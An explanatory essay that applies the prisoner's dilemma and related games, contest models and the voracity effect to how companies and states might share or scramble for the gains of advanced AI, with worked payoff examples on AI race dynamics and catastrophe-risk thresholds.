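# Sharing or grabbing the gains from AI: the prisoner's dilemma and what could prevent a scramble

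## The prisoner's dilemma and the division of AI gains

Many companies, governments and investors expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring great wealth and influence to whoever controls it. They could decide beforehand who will get what, through a tax law, a treaty or a company's own pledge. Or each could try to secure a larger part before the others do. Sharing here means keeping to an agreed division of the gains, or to the restraint that protects it, and grabbing means spending effort or taking risks to get more than the agreed part. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of situations in which everyone is tempted to grab but all end up worse off when everyone does. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

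Companies, governments and individuals have different things to gain or lose from AI. Companies compete for profit and customers, and for the computing power and researchers that better models require. Their investors hold equity whose value depends on winning. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, which the leading developers can earn back only by outpacing their competitors. Governments could gain or lose tax revenue, military power and diplomatic influence. Mills quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Individuals have a stake as shareholders, as employees, and as workers whose pay may shrink relative to the returns on capital. The economist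 Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that workers' share of national income was already falling and that AI will make it fall faster, because data centres absorb investment that would have employed far more people elsewhere.

A division can cover more than money. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to the finished systems, and the financial proceeds, which a government or company could pass on as cash, equity or tax revenue. They also take seriously the possibility that no agreement is needed, since people in most countries can already use the main chatbots and market forces may carry much of the benefit abroad. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* is less hopeful because governments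 treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict its spread, firms see little profit in poorer markets, and states have no common rules for access. Cheap access to a chatbot also doesn't give people a share of the profits or a say in how others use the most powerful systems, and a scramble seems most likely over those two things.

### Origin of the game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for discovering the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times, to see whether players would learn to reach the outcome that game theory predicted, in which both do badly. The colleagues did not play that way in every round. The mathematician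 John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, objected that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, so the experiment did not show that the theory was wrong about single play.

Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, came up with the story of the prisoners for an audience of Stanford psychologists. The name's earliest known appearance in print is in Luce and Raiffa's work of 1957, though many books credit it to Tucker. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells, with enough evidence to convict them only on a minor charge. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. They both serve moderate sentences if they both confess, and light ones if they both stay silent. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison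 than if they had both stayed silent.

Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting alone, which here means grabbing while the other shares. R, the reward, goes to each player when both share. P, the punishment, goes to each when both grab. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who shares while the other grabs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

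### A pool of 100

Suppose two actors, A and B, expect AI to yield gains worth 100 and have agreed to split them equally. An actor that grabs loses 25 in money, effort and risk. If only one grabs, it takes the whole pool and ends with 75. If both grab, neither gets ahead, so each takes half the pool and ends with 25.

| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 75 |
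| **A grabs** | A 75, B 0 | A 25, B 25 |

So T = 75, R = 50, P = 25 and S = 0. If B shares, A gets 50 by sharing or 75 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 0 by sharing or 25 by grabbing. Grabbing gives A 25 more whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy, a choice that gives a player more whatever the others choose. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both grab and get 25 each, when they could have had 50 each by sharing.

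That result is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both players are grabbing, one that switched to sharing would fall from 25 to 0. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium, because either player could rise from 50 to 75 by grabbing instead.

The dilemma can arise even when the agreed division is unequal. Suppose A, the stronger party, gets 70 under the agreement and B gets 30, while the other payoffs stay the same. A still prefers 75 to 70, B still prefers 75 to 30, and both still prefer the agreement to the 25 each would get in a scramble. The same is true of any split that gives each side more than 25 and less than 75. At 80 to 20 the dilemma disappears, because A no longer gains by grabbing and B would prefer the scramble to the agreement.

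Players need not be greedy to face a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs only rank outcomes by whatever each player cares about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, even generous ones, may each achieve less than if they had acted otherwise. A laboratory that wants to win because it trusts itself to use AI well, and trusts its rivals less, can be in a prisoner's dilemma with a laboratory that thinks the same. The stakes need not be financial either. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, a defence minister whose country faces a rival state considers whether to limit autonomous weapons. If both states keep the limit, they stay roughly level. If only one breaks it, that state gains a decisive advantage, and if both do, they end up in a costly and dangerous arms race.

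In a game that the players meet only once, each player's best choice depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size. The political scientist Oye (1985) makes this point about dealings between states in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. If the pool doubled to 200, A and B would each still be better off grabbing. With the original pool of 100, a penalty of 30 on every grab would change the order. Grabbing alone would then bring 45, less than the 50 from sharing, and grabbing against a grabber would bring a loss of 5, worse than the 0 from giving way.

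### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Small changes to the payoffs produce other games, which have different problems or none. The last column below changes only one number in the example of A and B.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Change to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | none |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | T falls from 75 to 40 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | P falls from 25 to −50 |
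| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | R falls from 50 to 20 |

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, and any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each prefers to share if the others will and to grab if they won't, so everyone sharing and everyone grabbing are both stable outcomes. The difficulty is being confident enough that the others will share.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, mutual grabbing is the worst result for both players, so a player who is sure the other will grab does better to give way.

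In deadlock, the players prefer everyone grabbing to everyone sharing, so there is no dilemma to solve. Oye advises observers of a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to reach a bargain they may never have wanted.

*GT-HarmBench* pairs races for AI capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Which game a given contest over AI resembles is debatable, however, and can depend on how much of the contest one looks at. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's payoff in one round is 2.4 for cutting corners alone, 2 if both players cut corners, 1 if both are careful, and 0.6 for being careful alone. A single round is therefore a deadlock. But cutting corners also builds up a risk of disaster, and once that risk can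 exceed about 13 per cent, two careful players do better over the whole race than two who cut corners, even though cutting corners still gives each player a higher payoff in every round.

### More than two players

In 1980 the psychologist Robyn Dawes defined the many-player dilemma by two conditions. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and every player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. When both hold, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, adds three more conditions to describe a dilemma that is hard to escape: several independent actors, choices that harm the others, and obstacles to enforcing an agreement. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure when its payoffs meet Dawes's two conditions, but leaves open how often they do.

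The example of A and B extends to any number of players. Suppose each is due an agreed 50, and each grab takes 50 from the others in equal parts, at the usual cost of 25 to the grabber. The grabber gains 25 however many players there are. With two players, the other loses 50. With six, each of the others loses 10, and with fifty-one, each loses 1. If everyone grabs, everyone still ends with 25, and a player who shares while all the rest grab still ends with 0. Spreading the harm also spreads the value of restraint. A's restraint was worth 50 to B, who had good reason to bargain for it. Among fifty-one players, it is worth 1 to each of the others, and hardly anyone would bother to bargain for that.

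The number of players matters in another way when the harm falls partly on the player who causes it. Suppose skipping a safety test earns a developer 50 and causes expected harm of 120, split evenly among all developers. With two developers, the one that skips the test bears 60 of the harm, so it ends up 10 behind. With three, it bears 40 and ends up 10 ahead; with twelve, it bears 10 and ends up 40 ahead. Yet if all the developers skip the test, each gains 50 and suffers 120. This is the usual reason for thinking that cooperation is harder in larger groups, and Oye reaches the same conclusion about states.

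The rule does not always hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that in realistic cases the temptation to defect depends not on the number of players but on how many already cooperate, growing as they increase because each further contribution to a common good adds less than the one before. The rule also assumes that each person's share of the harm shrinks as more people bear it. That would not be true of a catastrophe that killed everyone, since each developer would suffer its own loss in full. One developer's restraint would probably still matter less in a crowded field, but only because the others would go on running the risk.

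Many-player dilemmas also differ in how much harm a single defector can do. In the six-player version of the example, a lone grabber leaves each of the others with 40, well above the 25 they would get if everyone grabbed, so they can tolerate a free rider. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to a worse case, in which one defector leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His example is disarmament, where a single holdout could subjugate everyone who had given up their weapons. If AI yields ordinary profits, a company that defects looks more like the free rider. If it yields decisive military or political power, the danger is closer to Pettit's case, and one unreliable member could endanger a group of any size.

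### How AI is built, and who receives what it yields

Discussions of AI competition often conflate how fast and how safely developers build AI with who receives the gains. A developer might keep all its gains or give them away, whether it builds AI carefully or recklessly.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, deal with the first of these. They argue that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than they would like, and they list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), a small loss for whoever cooperates alone (an S that is not too low), little advantage from cheating (a T close to R) and a bad result for all if everyone cheats (a low P). The fifth is trust. In a strict prisoner's dilemma played once, trust does not help, because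 even if B is certain to share, A does better by grabbing and getting 75. Trust does help in a stag hunt, or when the parties expect to meet again.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. This dilemma is about the speed of development, and an agreement that provided the assurance could still leave open how the eventual profits are divided. Dennis and colleagues start from the gains and ask how people outside the leading countries might share in them.

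How the gains from AI are divided affects the race to build it, because the more the winner gets relative to the others, the more reason each competitor has to hurry and accept risks. For this reason, *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats dividing the benefits as a possible way to slow the race, because states that could count on the security benefits of American AI would have less reason to build a rival to it.

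## What is lost when everyone grabs

In the example of A and B, a grab cost a fixed 25. Real rivals choose how much to spend to get ahead, and the best amount depends on what the others spend. Economists call this a contest. Rivals spend resources to win a prize or a larger share of it, and none of them gets the spending back. The usual starting point is a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture existing wealth instead of creating more.

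### The Tullock contest

Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each receives a part of it in proportion to its spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y ends up with

V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending costs the rival 1 and brings in V × Y/(x + Y)² more of the prize. That gain shrinks as x grows, so the rival should keep spending until it has fallen to 1. If the rivals are all alike, they all spend the same x, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x and total spending equal to nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, and therefore

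x = V(n − 1)/n²

This is the model's only equilibrium, as Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, points out. Each rival keeps V/n² after its costs, where equal sharing without any spending would have given it V/n. For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each keeps | Each would get by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

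As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but together they waste more of the prize. The figures are the same if the winner takes everything and spending only raises a rival's chance of winning, as long as the rivals care about their average result, not the risk.

Two rivals end up in the same position as A and B in the payoff table. The contest isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, though, because the best amount for each to spend depends on what the other spends. If B spends 1, A does best to spend 9. If B spends 25, A should spend 25 too, and if B spends 64, A should cut back to 16. Sharing still fails without a binding agreement, because if one rival spends nothing, the other can take the whole prize for a token sum.

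The amount rivals waste depends on how strongly spending affects the result. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general formula, in which each rival's share depends on its spending raised to some power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, two rivals for a prize of 100 spend 12.5 each instead of 25. Rules that make extra spending less decisive therefore reduce the waste, even if nobody agrees to share.

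Rivals who value the prize differently may not both want an agreement. Suppose winning is worth 300 to A and 100 to B. A spends 56.25, B spends 18.75, and A gets three quarters of the prize. After costs, A has 168.75, more than the 150 it would get from an equal split, while B has 6.25 instead of 50. Corchón shows that a rival prefers the contest to an equal split once it values the prize about 2.4 times as much as the other does, so it would need more than half to agree to stop.

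In laboratory experiments, people usually spend even more than the formula predicts. Millner and Pratt ran the first in 1989, in which pairs of players competing for $8 spent an average of $2.24 each, against a prediction of $2. Across the 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, the median excess was 72 per cent, and in several of them the average player lost money. Four rivals who overspent by 72 per cent on a prize of 100 would spend 129 between them. People overspend partly because they like to win. When Sheremeta offered players a contest with a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent of them still paid to compete, and those who paid most also tended to spend most when there was real money to win. Players also make mistakes, and many care about beating the others as well as about their own winnings.

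Outside the laboratory, by contrast, the puzzle is that rent-seekers spend far less than the value of what they are after, which Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, describe as the "Tullock paradox". A weak link between spending and success could explain some of the gap. Either way, the 75 that four rivals spend follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast for any industry.

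### Producing or seizing

In Tullock's model the prize already exists, but Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and other economists built models in which the rivals also have to produce what they fight over. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007) sets out the basic version, in which two actors each divide their resources between useful production ("butter") and the means of taking or defending what is produced ("guns"). No court or government protects property, so all the butter is in dispute, and each actor gets a share in proportion to its guns. If each starts with 100 units of resources, each puts 50 into guns. Together they produce 100 units of butter instead of 200, and each gets 50 instead of 100.

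Starting with more doesn't help in this version. If one actor has 120 and the other 80, each still spends 50 on guns and ends up with 50, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The poorer side gains more from taking than from producing, so it puts a larger share of its resources into guns.

Skill at producing can even be a handicap. Suppose both actors start with 100 units of resources, but A gets four units of butter from each unit and B gets only one. A gives up more butter for each gun, so it buys half as many guns as B and receives a third of the total butter. A ends up with 83, though it could have produced 400 alone if its property had been safe. B ends up with 167, more than the 100 it could have produced alone, so B would refuse an agreement that only let each side keep what it produced. A would have to offer B part of the gains, and could easily do so and still come out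 ahead.

Armed rivals often settle instead of fighting, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas give three reasons. Fighting destroys part of what is at stake. Its result is uncertain, and most people prefer a sure share to a gamble with the same average payoff. Victory can also separate assets that belong together, leaving land on one side of a border and the people who farmed it on the other. Both sides can therefore prefer a settlement even without an outside authority to enforce it, because each side's guns protect its share.

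Even if the two sides settle without fighting, they still have to pay for their guns. If they divide the butter according to who would probably win a fight, each arms just as heavily as it would for war. Other rules of division do better. Suppose a fight would destroy half the butter. The sides could split that half equally, because peace saves it, and divide only the rest by strength. Guns would then affect the division of only half the butter, so each side would spend 33 on them instead of 50 and end up with 67 of butter.

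When the actors care a great deal about the future, settlements are also less secure than they look. Winning a fight now may weaken a rival permanently, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a far-sighted actor can value that more than dividing the gains peacefully over a long period.

Taking property out of dispute saves more than dividing it under threat. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) models two groups that arm over land that the law only partly protects. Each group spends a quarter of the value of the unprotected land on arms. If land worth 100 has no protection, each spends 25, as in the Tullock contest. If the law protects 80 of it, each spends 5. An agreement that covered most of the gains from AI could therefore save a good deal, provided the covered part was safe.

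In this model, spending on guns also rises with the price of what the land produces. Over some range of prices, an oil exporter becomes worse off when the price of oil rises, because the extra fighting costs more than the extra income.

### The voracity effect

Groups can waste a windfall without any violence. Tornell and Lane (1994), in *Are Windfalls a Curse?*, studied countries whose export prices suddenly rose, and asked why several of them spent more than the extra income even when everyone expected the boom to be short. They blamed a "voracity effect." When several powerful groups can draw on public money and nobody can restrain them, a windfall raises what the groups take by more than the windfall itself.

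The groups in their model include ministries, provinces, state-owned companies and unions. Public wealth earns a good return, but any group can take some of it and put it where the others can't reach it, such as a foreign bank account or an unprofitable factory that employs its supporters. Wealth kept there earns less. A group therefore leaves wealth in the common pool only if the pool still earns at least as much as the group's own store after the others have taken their part.

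Suppose two groups share a pool that earns 10 per cent a year, while their private stores earn 4 per cent. Each group can take 6 per cent of the pool a year and leave the other a return of 4 per cent, just enough to keep it in. Together they take 12 per cent, so the pool shrinks by 2 per cent a year. An export boom then raises the pool's return to 13 per cent. Each group can now take 9 per cent and still leave the other with 4. Together they take 18 per cent, so a windfall of 3 points has raised their total taking by 6 points, and the pool shrinks by 5 per cent a year. A group that held back would only leave more for the other. With n groups, total taking rises by n/(n − 1) times the windfall. All the extra income goes into poor investments, and no group ends up better off than without the boom.

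More groups make this problem milder, whereas more rivals make a Tullock contest more wasteful. With four groups, the same windfall of 3 raises total taking by 4 instead of 6. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) likewise finds that an economy grows faster when power is less concentrated. The exception is a single group in full control, which has no reason to hurry and saves a temporary windfall. The worst case in the model is two equally powerful groups.

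Tornell and Lane compared this prediction with what happened in seven countries. The table shows, for six of them, the change in the current account, which is a country's balance of income and spending with the rest of the world. This balance should improve when a country saves a temporary windfall.

| Country and boom | Control of public spending | Change in current account (% of national income) | Later growth per person (% a year) |
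|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon, coffee | Central | +0.4 | 2.2 |
| Costa Rica, coffee | Divided | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, coffee | Divided | −5.7 | −0.9 |
| Indonesia, oil | Central | +1.8 | 1.7 |
| Mexico, oil | Divided | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| Nigeria, oil | Divided | −1.3 | −2.2 |

The coffee boom followed a frost in Brazil in 1975, and the oil boom followed the Iranian revolution. Chile, the seventh country, changed from one kind of government to the other. In the 1960s, when business groups and unions had a strong hold on public spending, its current account tended to worsen when copper prices rose. In the 1980s, under General Pinochet, it tended to improve when they rose.

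Nigeria's steel industry is the clearest example of the waste. Two rival regions each got a mill that could make a million tons a year, though the whole country used only about half a million. The mills were supposed to cost $1 billion each, but one cost $2 billion and the other $4 billion, and neither ever ran above a quarter of its capacity.

Seven countries are too few to settle the question. Tornell and Lane used historical accounts to judge which governments had divided control, because formal categories such as federation or dictatorship did not predict the results. Such judgements are easy to fit to outcomes that are already known. The three governments that saved their windfalls were also authoritarian, and saving a windfall does not mean sharing it, so these cases offer little for someone who wants both to copy.

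Later theoretical work narrowed the claim. *Power, Growth, and the Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1996) found that the effect appears only if the groups are willing enough to shift consumption between periods. *Insecure Property Rights and Growth* (Long and Sorger, 2004) added a cost of taking money from the pool, such as the expense of lobbying or laundering money, and assumed that the groups also value wealth for its own sake. In this model, the cost makes public wealth grow more slowly, because groups become more reluctant to withdraw wealth and each can therefore take more before the others lose interest in the pool.

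Field evidence is mixed. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of 193 countries by Lei and Michaels, who found that discovering a giant oilfield raised the chance of armed conflict inside a country by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of about 10 percent. But some economists doubt that natural wealth harms countries at all, and others find that it does so only where institutions are weak. Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't easily show which view is right.

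Leibbrandt and Lynham (2017), in *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist?*, avoided that difficulty with an experiment. They put 258 people into groups of three and gave each group a pool of either $20 or $100. In each of up to five rounds, every member could claim any amount. Money left in the pool moved in instalments to a group account, where it earned 50 per cent before the members divided it equally. In the first round, each member claimed on average 37 per cent of the pool in the poorer groups and 68 per cent in the richer ones. The three members' claims therefore totalled about $22 for the small pool and $204 for the large one, an increase of $182 on a pool only $80 larger. The poorer groups ended with 7.2 per cent more than they started with, and the richer groups with only 1.5 per cent more.

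Other groups could first vote on how much of the pool to protect from claims, and this reversed the pattern. First-round claims fell to 18 per cent of the small pool and 9 per cent of the large one. The share was lower for the large pool because people with more at stake were keener to protect it. Over the whole game, 83 per cent of votes in the richer groups were for complete protection, against 58 per cent in the poorer groups. This is a reason to hope that people will agree on rules because the gains from AI are so large. But voting was free and the experimenters enforced every decision, whereas companies and states would have to make and enforce the rules themselves.

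### Gains that someone has to produce

Oil is in the ground whoever wins the right to sell it, but the gains from AI don't exist until someone builds and runs the systems. Competition may lead companies to build more of them, improve them faster and charge less. The law also protects a company's profits from its rivals much better than anything protected Nigeria's budget. If the voracity effect appears in AI, it will most likely affect the tax revenue from AI, which ministries, regions and contractors could all try to claim.

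In Corchón's version of the Tullock contest, the prize grows with the rivals' spending. Suppose it starts at 100 and every unit spent adds half a unit. Two rivals then spend 50 each, the prize grows to 150, and each takes 75. After costs each keeps 25, the same as when spending created nothing, because the rivals spend more when spending is more productive.

A scramble that is bad for every company in it can still be good for the public, leaving aside any safety the companies give up to get ahead. Suppose each unit the companies spend also gives users 0.8 units' worth of better or cheaper services. Together, the companies end up 50 worse off than if they had spent nothing and shared the original 100, but users gain 80, so society as a whole is 30 better off. If users gained only 0.3 for each unit, society would be 20 worse off.

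Price cuts are a separate case because they don't use anything up. If two AI companies compete so hard that they lose 60 of a possible 100 in profit to lower prices, their customers gain that 60. People who couldn't afford the old price gain as well. To the companies, this looks like the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement to avoid it would be a cartel, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

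Competition is not always the cheapest way to get these benefits. Military rivalry helped produce the internet and the computer, and someone could defend an AI race on the same grounds. Skaperdas and Vaidya ask why a government that wants civilian technology should fund weapons research and hope for useful by-products when it could fund civilian research directly. The answer depends on whether public funding would produce as much as rivalry does. That is far from obvious for commercial AI, which private investors are paying for.

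### Data centres, hiring and lobbying

Economists separate the two kinds of spending by who else gains from it. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as any situation in which people pay for efforts that work against one another, and pure conflict as the case in which those efforts do not benefit third parties. A war between two armies is close to pure conflict. Competition between two employees for a promotion is not, because their employer gains from the extra work, and neither is a football match, because the crowd enjoys it more when both teams try harder. Corchón concludes that a government concerned with general welfare would stop many contests of the first kind, such as fights over a monopoly, and might subsidise contests in research and development.

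Most AI spending is partly useful and partly wasteful. Much of it pays for data centres, which do useful work for customers. If companies build too many, they may have to rent out the spare capacity cheaply, which is bad for investors and good for users. The wasteful part is whatever a company spends only to be ahead of another, for example by paying a premium to open a site a few months sooner, or by training a model that does little that competitors' models can't. Nobody can tell from a company's accounts how much that is. Mills reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. That averages at least $1.4 trillion a year, compared with the more than $2 trillion that Skaperdas and Vaidya give for world military spending in 2023. If a tenth of the AI spending were wasteful, the waste would come to at least $140 billion a year. Krugman's separate complaint,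 that data centres draw investment away from projects that would employ more people, would apply even if a single company built them all.

When one laboratory outbids another for a researcher, the higher salary is a transfer from the laboratory to the researcher, not a loss to society. Society gains if the researcher does better work in the new job, or if high pay leads more people to train for the field. It loses if projects stall while people change employers, or if people leave universities and other industries where they would have been more useful.

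Lobbying comes closest to pure conflict, at least when companies lobby over which of them a rule will favour. If two companies spend equal amounts on opposite sides, the rule may end up the same as if neither had spent anything. Some of the money may do good, because lobbyists can give officials information they need. But Skaperdas and Vaidya point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries as cases in which lobbying spread misinformation. They also warn that regulators can come to think like the companies they regulate, and expect this to matter even more for AI than it has elsewhere. The lobbyists' fees may be the smallest part of the loss, since everyone has to live under the resulting rules.

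## When competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

Rivals who waste part of a prize by fighting over it could all gain from an agreement, but whether they would keep one depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Researchers who write down the payoffs disagree about whether the race for advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, although commentators often treat it as settled that it is. The researchers differ mostly because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner would gain, and how a country would fare if it came second.

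### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risks. One of them will get there first. The first receives A, and the other receives B, its benefit from adopting a technology that someone else built. (A and B are amounts here, not the names of the players.)

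If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that holds back is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the harm that AGI built in haste could do to everyone through misuse, war or a loss of human control.

Suppose the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, but it also incurs c. It therefore gains by accelerating if

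(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, the country will suffer c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice and accelerating is better. When the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is the larger side, holding back is the better response to a rival that holds back, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

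Let x be 0.3 and c be 10. The table shows three ways of dividing gains of 120 between the first country and the second.

| First gets, second gets | T (accelerate alone) | R (both hold back) | P (both accelerate) | S (hold back alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 |
| 75, 45 | 56 | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| 60, 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

When the gains are split 100 and 20, the left side of the inequality is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which exceeds 10, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the split is 75 and 45, the left side is only 6, and they are in a stag hunt. The total and the danger are the same in both cases, so the more equal split alone changes the game. Neither country would keep a promise to hold back in the prisoner's dilemma, but both would in the stag hunt if each expected the other to. The change comes at a split of 85 and 35. With 60 each, a country gains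 nothing by accelerating, whatever the other does.

Even in a stag hunt, a country needs some confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 60 per cent for the division of 75 and 45, and 20 per cent for 65 and 55. For 100 and 20 it is 160 per cent, so a country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

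Both countries must also believe that the winner will share the gains as agreed. Suppose the winner will have 100 and has promised to pass on 25. If both countries think there is an even chance that the winner will keep the promise, they expect 87.5 for coming first and 32.5 for coming second. The gap is then 55, and 0.2 × 55 = 11, which is just enough to bring the dilemma back. To remove the dilemma, both must think the winner is more than 60 per cent likely to keep the promise.

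The harm in this model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the harm were greater when both accelerated, the countries might be playing chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma. With the division of 100 and 20, suppose that each country still suffers a harm of 10 if one accelerates, but 30 if both do. Each country then ends up with 30 if both accelerate, less than the 34 it would get by holding back alone, so a country that was sure its rival would accelerate should hold back. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic, but they list the fixed harm among the assumptions that later work could change.

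### How likely a catastrophe has to be

In the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues more generally against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, replying to two writers who see no way out of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms-control agreement to be unstable, because a country a few months behind could stay behind for good. Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) amounts to using it, so a country that had held back could not retaliate.

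In the essay's model, nothing changes if nobody builds a superintelligence. A side that builds one safely gains W at the other's expense, so the other loses W. If the builder loses control of it, both sides lose D. Let q be the chance of that. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is worse than nothing when

q > W/(W + D)

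Above this threshold, neither side wants to build alone. The threshold is 10 per cent if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good (D = 9W), and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. It reaches 50 per cent only when D is no larger than W, although Ash thinks holding back makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

The next table sets W at 10 and D at 90.

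| Chance of catastrophe | T (build alone) | R (neither builds) | P (both build) | S (hold back alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

Passing the threshold makes a joint pause possible, but not easy. If D is 9W and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, each side should pause only if it is more than 44 per cent sure that the other will. At 11 per cent, just over the threshold, it would have to be 90 per cent sure. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that by the company heads' own estimates an agreement with China should be feasible. But at a risk of exactly 10 per cent, each side would need complete certainty about the other if D is 9W, and only 9 per cent confidence if D is 99W. The confidence needed depends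 heavily on how much worse than defeat people think a catastrophe would be, and they have no evidence from experience to settle that.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The optimist would build regardless of what the pessimist did. The pessimist, knowing this, would build too, because it expects −18 from racing and −26 from standing aside. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but the optimist would not keep to one without some penalty for breaking it. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to secure a pause.

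The author also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent every later one. If the winner controlled less than everything, W would be smaller and the threshold lower, which would favour restraint. If a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, the case for restraint would be stronger still, and the author notes that pausing could then be best whatever the other side did. But rival systems might also keep one another in check, and if that made a catastrophe less likely, building would become more attractive.

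### When waiting has a price

In the essay's model, nobody loses anything by waiting, and this matters a great deal. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would also bring each side a benefit of 10 from better medicine and economic growth, whoever built it, with W and D still at 10 and 90. Below a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, both sides would then prefer a race to a joint pause, so the game is a deadlock. Between 10 and about 18 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above that it is a stag hunt. The author accepts that deadlock can arise at low risk, when the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

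One reader of the essay objected that fast progress could allow people now in power to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government officials do not think this way, but that company heads might. The same reader suggested that the winner could control so much of the future that the benefit of winning would exceed the harm from a catastrophe. If W were twice D, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

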